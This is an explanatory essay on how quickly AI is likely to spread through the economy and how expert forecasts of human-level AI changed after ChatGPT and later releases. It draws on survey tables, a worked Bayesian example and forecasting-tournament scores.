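One reason for the delay is safety. When Narayanan, Kapoor and colleagues compiled about 50 uses of machine learning to make decisions about individuals, such as predicting who will commit a crime, they found that most relied on decades-old statistical techniques. More complicated models can fail in ways that are hard to foresee. A sepsis prediction tool from Epic, which sells software to hospitals, did well in internal tests but missed two thirds of cases in use. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis, so the tool had partly been detecting diagnoses that doctors had already made. These examples are good evidence about courts and hospitals, but low-risk tasks such as drafting an invoice don't require the same caution.

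Narayanan and Kapoor also argue that people and organisations change their habits slowly. In August 2024, 40% of American adults were using generative AI, but for only 0.5–3.5% of work hours, which implied a gain of 0.125–0.875 percentage points in labour productivity. Personal computers had reached only 20% of adults after three years, but they were expensive, while chatbots are cheap or free. Narayanan and Kapoor think PCs may well have spread faster when measured by hours of use.

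Another premise is that developers need real-world experience to make AI reliable at consequential work. AlphaZero, Google DeepMind's game-playing system, learned chess in hours by playing against itself, but self-driving cars could not safely learn from their own mistakes on public roads. Much of the knowledge within organisations is unwritten, so developers may have to learn afresh in each industry or even each firm. Tasks also tend to become cheap once machines can do them, and people move to other work, which makes it less likely that a large part of the economy will be automated all at once.

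If the argument is right, many practitioners are reacting to the wrong evidence. Narayanan and Kapoor (2025), in *A guide to understanding AI as normal technology*, write that neither a disappointing model nor a breakthrough should change how convincing people find their view, because they expect slow effects even if capabilities keep advancing quickly. They also have an explanation for why adoption feels so fast. People who got the internet in the 1990s had years to get used to it while computers became cheaper and websites multiplied. New AI features reach everybody at once, so people must keep deciding whether to use them, even if they usually decide against it.

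### Could AI spread faster than electricity?

The simplest objection to the historical comparison is that electricity needed power stations, wiring and new factories, while AI mostly reaches people through devices and connections they already have. The usual evidence for this objection is ChatGPT's growth. Narayanan and Kapoor reply that "deployment is not diffusion". They dismiss a popular chart showing that ChatGPT reached 100 million users in about two months, because two months is too short for people to reorganise their work. The chart also compares ChatGPT with services that had handicaps, such as Spotify, which was invitation-only at first.

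They are right that access is only part of diffusion, but some of their evidence has weakened. They note that a year after the chart ends, ChatGPT had grown only from 100 million users to 200 million. It has since more than quadrupled. They also note that almost a year after OpenAI introduced reasoning models, less than 1% of users used them on a given day. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, gave that figure for users who did not pay, and said it rose to 7% within days once GPT-5 began choosing the model automatically. This change removed much of the barrier without users having to learn anything, but companies can't so easily remove the need for a hospital to change its procedures.

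*AI is Not Normal Technology* makes a different objection, that the essay is too quick to infer from gradual effects that AI is continuous with past technologies. Effects that are gradual at first may not stay that way.

The delay could shrink if AI systems could do the work of adoption themselves. A factory owner in 1900 had to find engineers to redesign the building, but a capable agent could read a firm's documents, connect its software and train its staff. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, argued in *Situational Awareness* (2024) that an AI able to join a company like a remote employee would be easier to adopt than today's tools. Firms might therefore gain little from intermediate models, then a lot quickly from more capable ones.

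How well this reply works depends on what is causing the delay. *Lizka's Shortform*, an online forum post, lists five reasons why automation may be slow: AI can't yet do the task, people don't trust it to, customers prefer a human, organisations are slow to adopt it, or people deliberately protect human jobs. More capable agents would remove the first obstacle and probably shorten the delays in adoption. People might come to trust the agents once they had a good record, but building one takes time. Better agents would do little to change customers' preference for a human, and they could make workers more determined to protect their jobs. Narayanan and Kapoor mention American air traffic control, which still runs on mid-twentieth-century technology despite the obvious cost.

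The evidence on whether AI agents make adoption easier is mixed so far. In McKinsey's survey, 32% of respondents said their organisation had decided against buying a piece of software because coding agents could build it in-house, so AI is already doing some of the technical work of fitting software to a firm. But if agents made adoption easy, smaller organisations should benefit most, because they have the fewest specialists to do that work. Their use of agents did not grow in the year to mid-2026, though more capable agents may still change this.

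The remaining reply is that the most important early use of AI may need hardly any diffusion. A company that develops AI can give a new model to a few thousand of its own staff without a sales contract or a regulator's approval. If the model speeds up AI research, it could help build much more capable successors while most firms are still deciding whether to buy the old one. The AI Futures Project, which wrote *AI 2027*, a scenario in which AI rapidly becomes superhuman, takes this view. The first claim its *AI As Profoundly Abnormal Technology* disputes in Narayanan and Kapoor's essay is that advanced AI will be slow to diffuse. It predicts that within 2 to 10 years AI will begin improving itself in a loop, and that the resulting models will make present estimates of AI's limits irrelevant.

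*Lab vs. Life* traces much of the disagreement to whether a company can develop human-level AI in isolation or needs experience from wide use. In *Does AI Progress Have a Speed Limit?*, the AI researcher Ajeya Cotra questions Narayanan about the view that wide use is necessary. As she summarises it, developers must wait for data about failures in the real world, and people may not want to be guinea pigs while the system improves. This seems to constrain an AI that runs a hospital ward more than one that writes code, because a company can test code on its own computers.

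Narayanan and Kapoor do not think self-improvement would remove the obstacles outside the laboratory, but they concede that they are more likely to be wrong if it happens. *Common Ground between AI 2027 & AI as Normal Technology*, a joint statement by both groups in Asterisk, says the *AI 2027* group expects progress to accelerate rapidly around the time AI automates AI research, and the world to change radically within a decade. Present adoption figures can't show which group is right, since both could expect the same slow spread until AI research is automated.

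The case for delay applies less to harmful uses of AI. Kapoor and Narayanan acknowledged in their newsletter, *AI as Normal Technology*, in May 2026 that an attacker does not have to wait for an organisation to adopt AI. One person with a capable model might do serious damage while most firms are still running pilot projects. For such risks, Kapoor and Narayanan rely on better defences instead of slow diffusion.

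### What experts expect by 2030

In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel*, Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), including Narayanan, report forecasts from the LEAP panel's 339 experts. The median forecast was that generative AI would assist with 18% of US work hours in 2030. Manifold's *Share of US work hours assisted by AI in 2030?* gives the panel's forecasts for earlier years as 4% in 2025 and 8% in 2027. The forecasts imply growth of about 35% a year from 2025 to 2030, the same pace as the recent Census figures.

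The forecast for 2025 was probably too low. The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, whose research the question uses as its measure, put the share at 5.7% in August 2025. For 2030, a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on forecasts, has a middle estimate between 20% and 25%. It also gives about a one-in-five chance of an answer beyond the listed ranges, which run up to 50%. Very few people have traded in this market, so its difference from the experts' forecast means little.

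Narayanan and Kapoor's figures for 2024 imply a productivity gain of about a quarter of a percentage point for each percentage point of work hours spent with AI. At that ratio, an increase from 4% to 18% of work hours would raise American productivity by about 3.5% over five years, a substantial benefit but far from an industrial revolution. Better tools could raise the ratio. Some of the largest changes would also not show up in this measure, because it includes only hours in which a person works with AI. An agent that did a whole job overnight by itself would add nothing to it.

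## How expert forecasts moved after research results and product releases

A forecaster should change a date only when something surprising happens. Someone who expected language models to improve quickly has no reason to revise a timeline when they do. Research can therefore move fast while forecasts stay still, as roughly happened between 2016 and 2022. The predicted dates then moved much closer in little more than a year.

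### Polls before ChatGPT

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom polled four groups of specialists in 2012 and 2013. Their paper, *Future progress in artificial intelligence* (reposted in 2025), defines "high-level machine intelligence" as a machine that can do most human professions at least as well as a typical person, an easier milestone than the one AI Impacts gives the same name. Participants could choose any year up to 5000, or "never".

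| Group | 10% chance (median) | 50% chance (median) | 50% chance (mean) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Conference on the philosophy and theory of AI | 2023 | 2048 | 2092 |
| Conferences on artificial general intelligence (AGI) | 2022 | 2040 | 2073 |
| Greek AI association | 2020 | 2050 | 2097 |
| 100 leading AI researchers | 2024 | 2050 | 2072 |

The means are later than the medians because a few people chose years far in the future, and nobody could balance them by choosing a year in the past. Attendees of conferences on AGI, meaning AI with roughly the full range of human abilities, expected the milestone eight to ten years earlier than everyone else did. They also supplied the most answers, so the overall median was 2040.

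In AI Impacts' 2016 survey, experts gave even odds of reaching its milestone by 2061. Because the survey asked about a harder milestone than Müller and Bostrom's earlier poll and had different respondents, this date doesn't show that experts had become more cautious. The two milestone definitions are easy to confuse, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* uses the earlier poll's definition to describe AI Impacts' results.

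In a more comparable survey in late 2019, Baobao Zhang and colleagues asked machine-learning researchers when machines would be able to do every or almost every human task. The combined forecast was a 50% chance by 2060. That date was almost the same as in 2016, although Google had since published BERT and OpenAI had published GPT-2.

### Eight years of AI Impacts surveys

| Survey | Respondents | Even chance of HLMI | Years away | Even chance of FAOL | Years away |
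|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 352 | 2061 | 45 | about 2136 | about 120 |
| 2022 | 738 | 2060 | 38 | 2164 | 142 |
| October 2023 | 2,778 | 2047 | 24 | 2116 | 93 |
| December 2024 | 1,580 | 2042 | 18 | 2098 | 74 |

Not everyone answered every question. In 2023, Grace and colleagues got 1,714 answers about high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 774 about full automation of labor (FAOL). AI Impacts first reported the 2022 forecast for HLMI as 2059, then changed it after cleaning the data and correcting some code. The dates for 2024 come from Portfolio, which reports that AI Impacts wrote to 19,874 addresses, received 2,052 replies and removed the people it had invited by mistake.

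Between the 2016 and 2022 surveys, researchers invented the transformer, trained GPT-3 and largely solved protein structure prediction. The forecast date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved by one year, and the date for full automation of labor (FAOL) moved almost 30 years later. Over the next fourteen months, which included the launches of ChatGPT and GPT-4, the HLMI date moved 13 years earlier and the FAOL date 48 years earlier.

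As a group, the 2023 respondents expected waits for HLMI and FAOL that were about a third shorter than in the previous survey, although the FAOL date moved by many more years. Measured from 2023, the even-chance date for HLMI went from 37 years away to 24, a drop of 35%. The wait for FAOL fell from 141 years to 93, or 34%. The date by which HLMI had a 10% chance moved only from 2029 to 2027, but this also shortened the wait by a third, from six years to four. The 2024 respondents then cut the waits for HLMI and FAOL by about another fifth.

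Forecasts for particular tasks changed less. Grace and colleagues asked about 32 of the same tasks in 2022 and 2023, and the date by which experts gave AI an even chance of doing a task moved only 1.0 year earlier on average. It moved earlier for 21 tasks and later for 11. Most of these tasks were forecast to be less than ten years away, so their dates could hardly have moved thirteen years earlier. But even for a task eight years away in 2022, one year is only about a seventh of the wait remaining in 2023.

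Some forecasts also changed much more than the average. AI Impacts reported that the expected wait for an AI that could write bestselling fiction fell by more than half, which put the expected date at about 2030. Respondents expected machines to be able to do the whole job of an AI researcher 25 years sooner than the 2022 respondents had.

Two explanations fit the difference between the tasks and HLMI. Respondents may have learned little about when AI would fold laundry but a lot about how much one general method can do, and that matters most for a milestone that includes every task. Or they may have had less specific knowledge on which to base their HLMI forecasts. A roboticist knows what a laundry-folding robot still gets wrong, but nobody has a list of what remains before HLMI, so a change of mood could shift those forecasts more easily.

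### What could explain thirteen years

A change in who answered is the easiest explanation to test. AI Impacts invited authors from two conferences in 2022 and from six venues in 2023. Grace and colleagues found that the added venues had no notable effect on opinion. In the journal version of their paper, they also report that most groups they compared responded at similar rates. The 2024 survey used the same six venues as the 2023 survey, so a change of venues can't explain the five-year shift in the HLMI date between those two surveys.

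The way AI Impacts asked the question doesn't explain the change either. AI Impacts' *What do ML researchers think about AI in 2022?* (2022) reports that people asked how many years it would take for HLMI to reach a given probability put an even chance 29 years away, while people asked for the probability of HLMI within a given number of years put it 46 years away. In 2023 the two figures were 17 and 34, each twelve years lower.

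Each round of the AI Impacts survey samples a new group of researchers, so the results don't establish that any individual researcher changed their mind. The field was growing quickly, and many of the 2023 respondents may have been students in 2022. This would matter more if newcomers and veterans gave very different dates for high-level machine intelligence, but AI Impacts found no sign of that in 2016 or 2023.

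Public attention is harder to rule out. By October 2023, AI had been in the news for almost a year, and thousands of people had signed open letters about its dangers. People tend to overestimate the likelihood of things that are vivid and easy to remember. If attention had made respondents more excited or alarmed, I would expect most of their answers to move in the same direction, but they thought a third of the tasks would take longer. The share who wanted "much more" priority for research on AI safety was also about a third in both years, even though the open letters were about safety.

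Answers about danger also moved at a different time from answers about dates. Portfolio reports that the median estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction, or a similarly severe and permanent loss of human power, doubled from 5% in 2023 to 10% in 2024. The HLMI date moved by only five years in that round. Attention may still have affected answers to the HLMI question in particular, since it is the vaguest.

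Researchers may also have followed one another. Grace and colleagues asked 671 respondents how much they disagreed with the typical AI researcher about the timing of HLMI, and 44% said "not much", 46% "a moderate amount" and 10% "a lot". Most respondents therefore didn't think they were repeating a common view, but people can be influenced without knowing it, and they may be wrong about what the typical researcher thinks. It can be reasonable to follow an admired colleague who announces a shorter timeline, because the colleague may know something others don't. But if a hundred people do so, their new forecasts add no evidence beyond the colleague's own.

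The remaining explanation is new information. Some of what came out in those fourteen months was new to everyone outside OpenAI, such as how much better GPT-4 did than its predecessors on university and professional exams. Less about ChatGPT was new, because OpenAI had already published its main techniques and developers had been paying for similar models since January 2022.

### How far a launch should move someone who knew the research

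Bayes' rule gives a rough estimate of how much a product release should change a forecast. Suppose someone who knows nothing about language models thinks there is a 20% chance that high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) will arrive within 20 years. She thinks a chatbot as good as ChatGPT has a 90% chance of appearing by the end of 2022 if HLMI is that near, and a 30% chance if it isn't. Her likelihood ratio is the first of these two chances divided by the second, which is 3.

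She updates by multiplying her odds by this ratio. A probability of 20% means odds of 20 to 80, or 0.25. When the chatbot appears, her odds become 0.25 × 3 = 0.75, which is a probability of 0.75 ÷ 1.75, or 43%.

The other person is a researcher who has used GPT-3 and read about OpenAI's work with human feedback. He expects such a chatbot whether or not HLMI is near, so he puts the chances at 90% if it is and 75% if it isn't. The resulting likelihood ratio of 1.2 raises his odds to 0.3 and his probability to 23%.

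| | Newcomer | Researcher |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of the chatbot if HLMI is near | 90% | 90% |
| Chance of the chatbot if HLMI is not near | 30% | 75% |
| Probability that HLMI is near, before the launch | 20% | 20% |
| The same, after the launch | 43% | 23% |
| The same, if no such chatbot had appeared | 3% | 9% |

These numbers are invented, but the last row is useful for checking anyone's claim that a launch changed their mind. If you were fairly sure a product would appear if HLMI was near, its absence should have made you much less confident that HLMI was near. The effect is smaller for a product that seemed unlikely in either case. If the newcomer had put the chances at 30% if HLMI was near and 10% if it wasn't, the ratio would still be 3, but the chatbot's absence would have lowered her probability only to 16%.

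The same method also works for the surveys. A smooth curve through the two published points for 2022, 10% by 2029 and 50% by 2060, gives about a 35% chance of HLMI by 2047. The 2023 respondents gave 50%, which implies a likelihood ratio of about 1.8. If ChatGPT's release warranted a ratio of 1.2, a factor of 1.5 remains for GPT-4, the models from rival companies and everything else that happened in those fourteen months. The 50% date moved from 2047 to 2042 in the next round, which implies a ratio of about 1.4.

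The thirteen-year shift in the even-chance date was not necessarily an overreaction. Forecasters spread their probability thinly over distant decades, so a moderate change in probability moves that date a long way. But the calculation treats thousands of respondents as one person, and some of them may have overreacted while others ignored the news.

The launch may also have justified a figure above 1.2, even for someone who knew every technique behind it. Nobody knew beforehand how many people would want to use a chatbot. Once millions did, investors had a reason to spend far more on AI, and by January 2023 newspapers were reporting that Microsoft would put $10 billion into OpenAI. More money buys more computing power and more researchers, so a product's popularity can bring HLMI closer even if the product contains no new science. A researcher might reasonably shorten a timeline for this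 reason, but should do so only once, when the money becomes likely, and not again at each later launch it funds.

AI Digest's *AI 2025 Forecasts* (2025) explains that OpenAI announced its o3 model while people were still answering a survey of forecasts for 2025, so forecasts from before and after the announcement can be compared. *How 2025 AI forecasts fared so far* reports that o3 scored 24% on FrontierMath, a benchmark of hard mathematics problems. This was already above earlier participants' median forecast for the end of 2025, and those who answered after the announcement gave much higher forecasts.

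That update was unavoidable, because a record can't fall below its present level. It doesn't show that the participants also moved their HLMI forecasts earlier. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* points out that improved benchmark scores may or may not lead to wider effects. It gives the example of Eli Lifland, a co-author of *AI 2027*, whose median date for AGI was about 2031, and Ege Erdil, a co-founder of the company Mechanize, who has argued that AGI is several decades away. They disagree largely about what better scores would lead to, so both could raise a benchmark forecast by the same amount and still have timelines decades apart.

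### Forecasts that people can revise

On the forecasting site Metaculus, the predicted date for "weakly general AI" moved several years closer in the spring of 2022, when Google published PaLM, a large language model, and its sister company DeepMind published Gato, a single network that could perform hundreds of tasks. ChatGPT came out more than six months later, so these forecasters, at least, were responding to research before there was a popular product.

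Between August 2025 and July 2026, the forecast date for the same question moved later, to August 2028, even though the best score on ARC-AGI-2 passed 90% in that period.

The terms of the question may explain much of this. A single system must pass a demanding version of the Turing test, score at least 90% on Winograd schemas, do well on a school mathematics exam, and explore every room of the 1984 video game *Montezuma's Revenge* after less than 100 hours of play. It must also have seen fewer than ten of the mathematics exams in training, which is hard for developers to guarantee when they train on most of the web. A forecaster may believe that AI is already good enough but still expect it to take years for somebody to build and test a system that meets all the conditions, in which case the date reflects the question's wording more than the state of AI.

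The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP) has the advantage of surveying the same people more than once. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) compares the panel's forecasts from summer 2025 with those from April and May 2026. The panelists rated AI's likely impact by 2040 on Nate Silver's Technological Richter Scale, where credit cards are level 7, electricity is level 8 and agriculture is level 9.

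| Group | Expected level, summer 2025 | Expected level, spring 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Experts | 7.86 | 8.06 |
| Superforecasters | 7.50 | 7.89 |
| Public | 7.18 | 7.25 |

About three quarters of participants stayed within one level of their earlier forecast, while 15% raised it by more than one level and 11% lowered it by more than one level. The average rose mainly because slightly more people made large increases than large decreases, and because many made small changes. The share of experts who thought "technology of the century" (level 8) was the most likely outcome rose from 38% to 53%.

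The superforecasters moved about twice as far as the experts and closed half the distance between the two groups. They may have learned from the experts' published forecasts, or both groups may have responded to the same events, which would have moved the superforecasters more because they had started lower. Either way, the question was about impact rather than ability, so this is some of the best evidence that expectations of actual change rose over those nine months, though only by a small amount.

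LEAP also covered AGI, defined as a commercial system that outperforms the 90th-percentile professional on at least 90% of the tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, at no more than five times the cost of a person. The median expert gave an 80% chance that, before 2100, most of the panel would agree that such a system exists. If that happens, the median expert expected it in 2050, with a 25% chance by 2039 and 75% by 2065. The superforecasters also gave 80%, with a median of 2047.

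Newspapers tend to leave out the condition. If there is a 20% chance that it won't happen this century, its overall chance doesn't reach 50% until after 2050. A straight line between the experts' figures for 2050 and 2065 puts that date at about 2057.

That is fifteen years later than the latest HLMI date from AI Impacts, even though LEAP's milestone is easier in most respects. It excludes physical work and a tenth of the tasks in each job, and it allows machines to cost more than people. The dates may differ because the LEAP panel includes economists and policy specialists, because its question depends on when a majority will agree, or because the two organisations combine answers differently. The choice of survey changes the date by more than the events of 2022 and 2023 did.

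The only poll covering the months after GPT-6 Astra's release is very small. Playtech's *Cercetătorii avertizează asupra celui mai mare risc al AI* (2026), an article in Romanian, reports that the news site Cybernews polled 103 AI researchers in early October 2026. The poll defined AGI as a system that can do a wide range of intellectual tasks at least as well as a well-trained person. About 22% said AGI already exists, 24% expected it within two years and 19% in three to five years.

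Yet 52% said that AGI would require a fundamental breakthrough. Since the first three groups make up 66% of the sample, at least 18% of respondents must think both that a breakthrough is necessary and that AGI is here or less than about five years away. Some of them may expect the breakthrough soon. Others may have answered from an impression of how fast the field is moving, without considering what their answer implied. The poll is too small, and its definition too loose, to treat its results as a continuation of the AI Impacts series.

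### People who changed their minds in public

The best-known change of mind is Geoffrey Hinton's. When he left Google in May 2023, he told the New York Times that he no longer held his earlier view of when machines would become smarter than people: "I thought it was 30 to 50 years or even longer away." A few days later, he wrote that he now predicted 5 to 20 years, without much confidence.

One of Hinton's reasons was that PaLM could explain why a joke was funny. Another was that thousands of copies of a digital model can learn different things and share them at once, which brains can't do. Google had described PaLM's ability to explain jokes in April 2022, so Hinton, who worked there, was not simply reacting to ChatGPT. He had also known for decades that programs can be copied, but he came to think it mattered more. Surveys can't easily show whether someone changed a forecast because of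 new evidence or because they drew a new conclusion from old facts.

Yoshua Bengio, who shared the 2018 Turing Award with Hinton and Yann LeCun, told a US Senate subcommittee in July 2023 that human-level AI might be a few years or a few decades away. In a later TED talk, quoted in International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans* (2026), he said that researchers had expected it in "decades or centuries" but that it might arrive "in a few years". Bengio has said that his views changed in the months after he started using ChatGPT. He knew the research as well as almost anyone, so by the reasoning above the product should have changed his views only a little. But he may have learned something from using it, such as how hard its limits were to find, that he hadn't learned from the papers.

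LeCun, then Meta's chief AI scientist, drew the opposite conclusion from the same launch. In January 2023 he said ChatGPT was "not particularly innovative" in its techniques. He has continued to argue that language models won't lead to human-level intelligence, and in late 2025 he left Meta to start a company pursuing a different approach, in which systems learn how the physical world behaves. He disagrees mainly about the method. In October 2024 he said his preferred approach might take a decade to reach human-level AI, which is sooner than the even-chance date that researchers gave AI Impacts two months later.

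Three leading AI researchers saw the same product, and two of them shortened their timelines. The third, LeCun, thinks the method behind it will not lead to HLMI. If he is right, better chatbots are not evidence that HLMI is close, however fast they improve. Forecasters who agree about the speed of progress can still disagree about when HLMI will arrive, because they disagree about whether current methods can produce it.

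Some forecasters have moved their dates later. The Independent's *AI ‘could be last technology humanity ever builds’* reports that Daniel Kokotajlo, who led the *AI 2027* project, moved his forecast to "around 2030" at the end of 2025 because progress seemed "somewhat slower" than in the scenario. According to Malcolm Murray, an author of the International AI Safety Report, many others had also lengthened their timelines over the previous year as they realised how uneven AI's performance was and how slowly the world changes. His comments appear in Antena 3's *Sfârșitul vine mai târziu, AI-ul nu va mai distruge lumea în curând*, a Romanian report based on a Guardian article.

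AI systems kept breaking benchmark records throughout that year, so these forecasters were not simply following research results. The unevenness of AI abilities is a reason to expect HLMI later, because a machine that fails at some tasks can't do all of them, but the world's slowness to change should push back only forecasts of transformation.

Kokotajlo's group, the AI Futures Project, reversed direction within a year. *Handoff at Frontier AI Companies* (2026) cites a November 2026 update from the group, whose title says that the "intelligence explosion", in which AI rapidly improves itself, looks likely to happen "in 2027 After All". In the same month, Croxton (2026), in *‘I was seriously wrong’*, reported on the military news site Defense One that some experts thought superintelligent AI could arrive as early as 2027. The argument given, which doesn't involve product releases, was that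 AI is speeding up research and this might create a runaway loop.

Headlines such as "I was seriously wrong" are a poor guide to what experts in general believe, because researchers who change their forecasts are more newsworthy than those who have kept the same date for ten years. Experts may also misremember their earlier forecasts. Hinton's "30 to 50 years" was his recollection in 2023 of what he used to think, and people who have changed their minds may remember their old views as more extreme than they were.

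In March 2025, Benjamin Todd argued that there was a significant chance of AGI by 2030, and some readers accused him of believing the hype from AI companies. He also wrote down what the existing trends implied for the end of 2026. In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026), he compared those numbers with the results in October 2026, found they were too low, and concluded, "I underestimated the rate of progress."

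## Whether working in AI makes people better at forecasting it

Benjamin Todd is a writer, not an AI researcher. Would someone who builds AI systems have guessed better? Working in AI might help in three ways. It teaches people which improvements are nearly ready and which problems nobody knows how to approach. It can give them a feel for how useful current systems are, because they use them for real work. It might also make them better at turning evidence into probabilities, keeping those probabilities consistent and learning from forecasts that turn out wrong.

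Someone can understand AI methods, know the products well, or have practice at forecasting without having the other two. A theorist may understand why a training method works but rarely use the products, while a translator may know exactly where a chatbot fails but not know how its developers trained it. Few people in either position have written down a forecast and scored it.

Grace and colleagues describe the researchers they survey mainly as experts in the technology who, as far as the team knows, have no unusual skill at forecasting. They also point out that the researchers' answers differ so much that only some can be close to the truth. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* cites a long study in which political experts made less accurate predictions than crude statistical extrapolations. It gives two reasons to hope that surveys of AI researchers do better. Progress in fields such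 as computer hardware and solar energy has been regular over long periods, even though nobody could predict the individual breakthroughs, and an average of many forecasts usually beats a randomly chosen one.

### Scores from forecasting tournaments

For years, people who doubted AI experts' forecasts cited a 2012 paper by Stuart Armstrong and Kaj Sotala. *How We're Predicting AI* analysed 95 predictions of when human-level AI would arrive, some of them from the 1950s. More than a third put it 15 to 25 years after the prediction, and experts' predictions looked much like everyone else's. AI Impacts later found that the comparison with non-experts relied on a misread spreadsheet column. The column recorded how each person had reached the prediction, for example by appealing to authority, and not whether they were an expert. Armstrong and Sotala agreed that they had made a mistake. The cluster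 at 15 to 25 years doesn't depend on that column, but the paper is no longer evidence that expertise makes no difference.

Tournaments provide better evidence because participants give probabilities that can be scored later. In 2022, 80 superforecasters and 89 experts on AI, pandemics, nuclear war and other dangers took part in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Assessing Near-Term Accuracy in the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, published in September 2025, scored the 38 questions whose answers were known by mid-2025. The institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* gives the probabilities each group had assigned to advances that AI later achieved.

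| Outcome | Experts in the subject | Superforecasters | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH (competition problems) | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on MMLU (exam questions up to postgraduate level) | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY (questions about long texts) | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |

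Neither group thought any of these outcomes likely, but the experts gave each one a higher probability than the superforecasters did. By Bayes' rule, the ratio in the last column measures how strongly each result favours the experts' forecasts over the superforecasters'. If the four results were independent, the ratios would multiply to about 65 to 1. But rapid improvement in language models caused all four, so they are closer to a single piece of evidence with a ratio between 2 and 4.

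Across all 38 questions, experts answering within their own fields were almost exactly as accurate as superforecasters. Both did far better than educated members of the public. However, individual forecasters in both groups failed to beat simple rules that predicted either no change or a continuation of the current trend. These rules had an advantage because many questions were about rare events that did not happen or quantities that change slowly. The median of everyone's forecasts was much more accurate than a typical individual's, but it still showed no sign of beating the trend rule.

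Some of the AI experts' advantage may have come from following the news in their field, which an attentive outsider could also have done. Jacob Steinhardt, a computer scientist at Berkeley, commissioned forecasts of scores on MATH and MMLU, and compared several groups' predictions in *AI forecasting two years in* (2023). In the first stage of the tournament, the superforecasters gave only a 5% chance that the best MATH score would exceed 55% by 2024. They had missed Minerva, a Google model that raised the record from 7% to 50% around the time they were answering. Steinhardt notes that the experts may have done better simply because they knew about Minerva.

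Steinhardt's own forecasts show what deeper knowledge can add. In July 2022 he predicted the best scores on two benchmarks for the following June, and both results fell near the middle of his range. In his written reasoning, he correctly expected gains from larger models and from better use of step-by-step reasoning, but forgot that developers would train the larger models on more data. A year earlier, by his own account, he and other experts he talked to had underestimated progress. He suggests that experts do better when they make formal forecasts, with a small reward for accuracy, than when they guess casually in conversation. The experts who agree to make formal forecasts may also be better forecasters to begin with.

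Steinhardt ranked the forecasts of the tournament's AI experts above those of its superforecasters but below those of the Metaculus crowd, which anyone can join. Forecasters have not always guessed too low. *Takeaways from the Metaculus AI Progress Tournament* describes a 2021 analysis of 64 resolved AI questions, which found weak and inconclusive evidence that Metaculus forecasts had been biased towards faster progress than occurred.

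The AI experts' forecasts were less consistent than the superforecasters'. *What do XPT forecasts tell us about AI timelines?* reports a survey of participants after the tournament. The survey defined "transformative AI" as any scenario in which world output in some year exceeds 115% of the highest output in any earlier year. The 23 AI experts who answered gave a median 15% chance of this by 2070. When asked about the same growth without the term "transformative AI", they gave it a 5% chance by 2100. The second figure should be at least as high as the first, because anything that happens by 2070 has also happened by 2100. The superforecasters made the same mistake by a smaller margin, with 3.8% by 2070 and 3% by 2100.

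The experts in the tournament expected a loosely human-level "advanced AI" in 2046 and the superforecasters in 2060, though only nine AI experts answered that question. The experts had been less surprised by the benchmarks, but people who are right about next year's scores may not be right about the distant future. The Forecasting Research Institute found practically no correlation between participants' accuracy on the 38 questions and their views on the risk of human extinction. *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk* (Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that four months of discussion, with rewards for sharing good arguments, hardly changed either side's views.

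Experts have continued to underestimate progress since then. In late 2025, the LEAP panel forecast the best score on the hard problems of LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark. The median expert predicted 14% for 2026 and 33% for the end of 2030, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*. OpenAI's GPT-5.2 reached 33% soon after the survey closed, about five years earlier than the median expert had predicted.

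A reader of that report pointed out that the set had only 15 problems, so 33% means five correct answers and 14% means about two. When the panelists were asked, the four best models had each solved one problem, and together they had solved three different ones. GPT-5.2 therefore added only two problems that no model had solved before. This was a smaller advance than the percentages suggest, but it still amounted to five years of expected progress.

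### Milestones that came early and late

The AI Impacts surveys offer another test because respondents predict when AI will be able to do particular tasks. The 2016 respondents did fairly well at first. Their forecasts implied that AI systems would meet about nine of the survey's 32 milestones by February 2023, and the systems had met about ten, though several cases are arguable.

The Brier score, a common measure of such forecasts, is the average squared difference between the probability and the outcome, which is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. A perfect forecaster scores 0, and someone who always says 50% scores 0.25. The respondents' median forecasts scored about 0.21. The forecasts would have scored 0.26 with every expected wait multiplied by 1.5, and 0.29 with every wait divided by 1.5. So the respondents had the overall speed about right, but some individual forecasts were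 far too early and others far too late.

| Task in the 2016 survey | Even-chance date | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Play new levels of the game *Angry Birds* better than the best people | about 2020 | Not met by early 2023 |
| Beat the best StarCraft II players, using only video of the screen | about 2021 | DeepMind's AlphaStar beat most players in 2019 but not reliably the best |
| Fold laundry as well as a person | about 2022 | Not met by early 2023 |
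| Match the best entrants in the Putnam mathematics competition | about 2051 | DeepSeek reported 118 points out of 120 on the 2024 paper in November 2025 |

Milestones in games and robotics mostly came later than researchers had expected, while those in writing, programming and mathematics came sooner. For some tasks, the 2022 respondents' forecasts were less accurate than those of earlier respondents. They expected several milestones to take about five years, but ChatGPT reached them within months.

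Three of the longest forecasts from 2023 concern research. Respondents to Grace and colleagues' survey expected AI to prove theorems publishable in top mathematics journals in 22 years, or by 2045. The survey's full description of the task requires a system to do this "routinely and autonomously" and also to think of the theorems to prove.

AI has moved much closer to that in three years. In February 2026, OpenAI tried an internal model on the ten research-level problems of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. OpenAI acknowledged in *Our First Proof submissions* (2026) that such proofs are hard to verify without expert review. In August, OpenAI's *Ten advances in mathematics and theoretical computer science* reported solutions to, or substantial progress on, ten long-standing problems. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI's Unreleased Model Astra Solves Ten Major Open Mathematics Problems*,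 quotes the company's estimate that finding the solutions would have cost a customer roughly $2,000. People then wrote the manuscripts with the model's help, and the model translated the arguments into Lean so a computer could check them.

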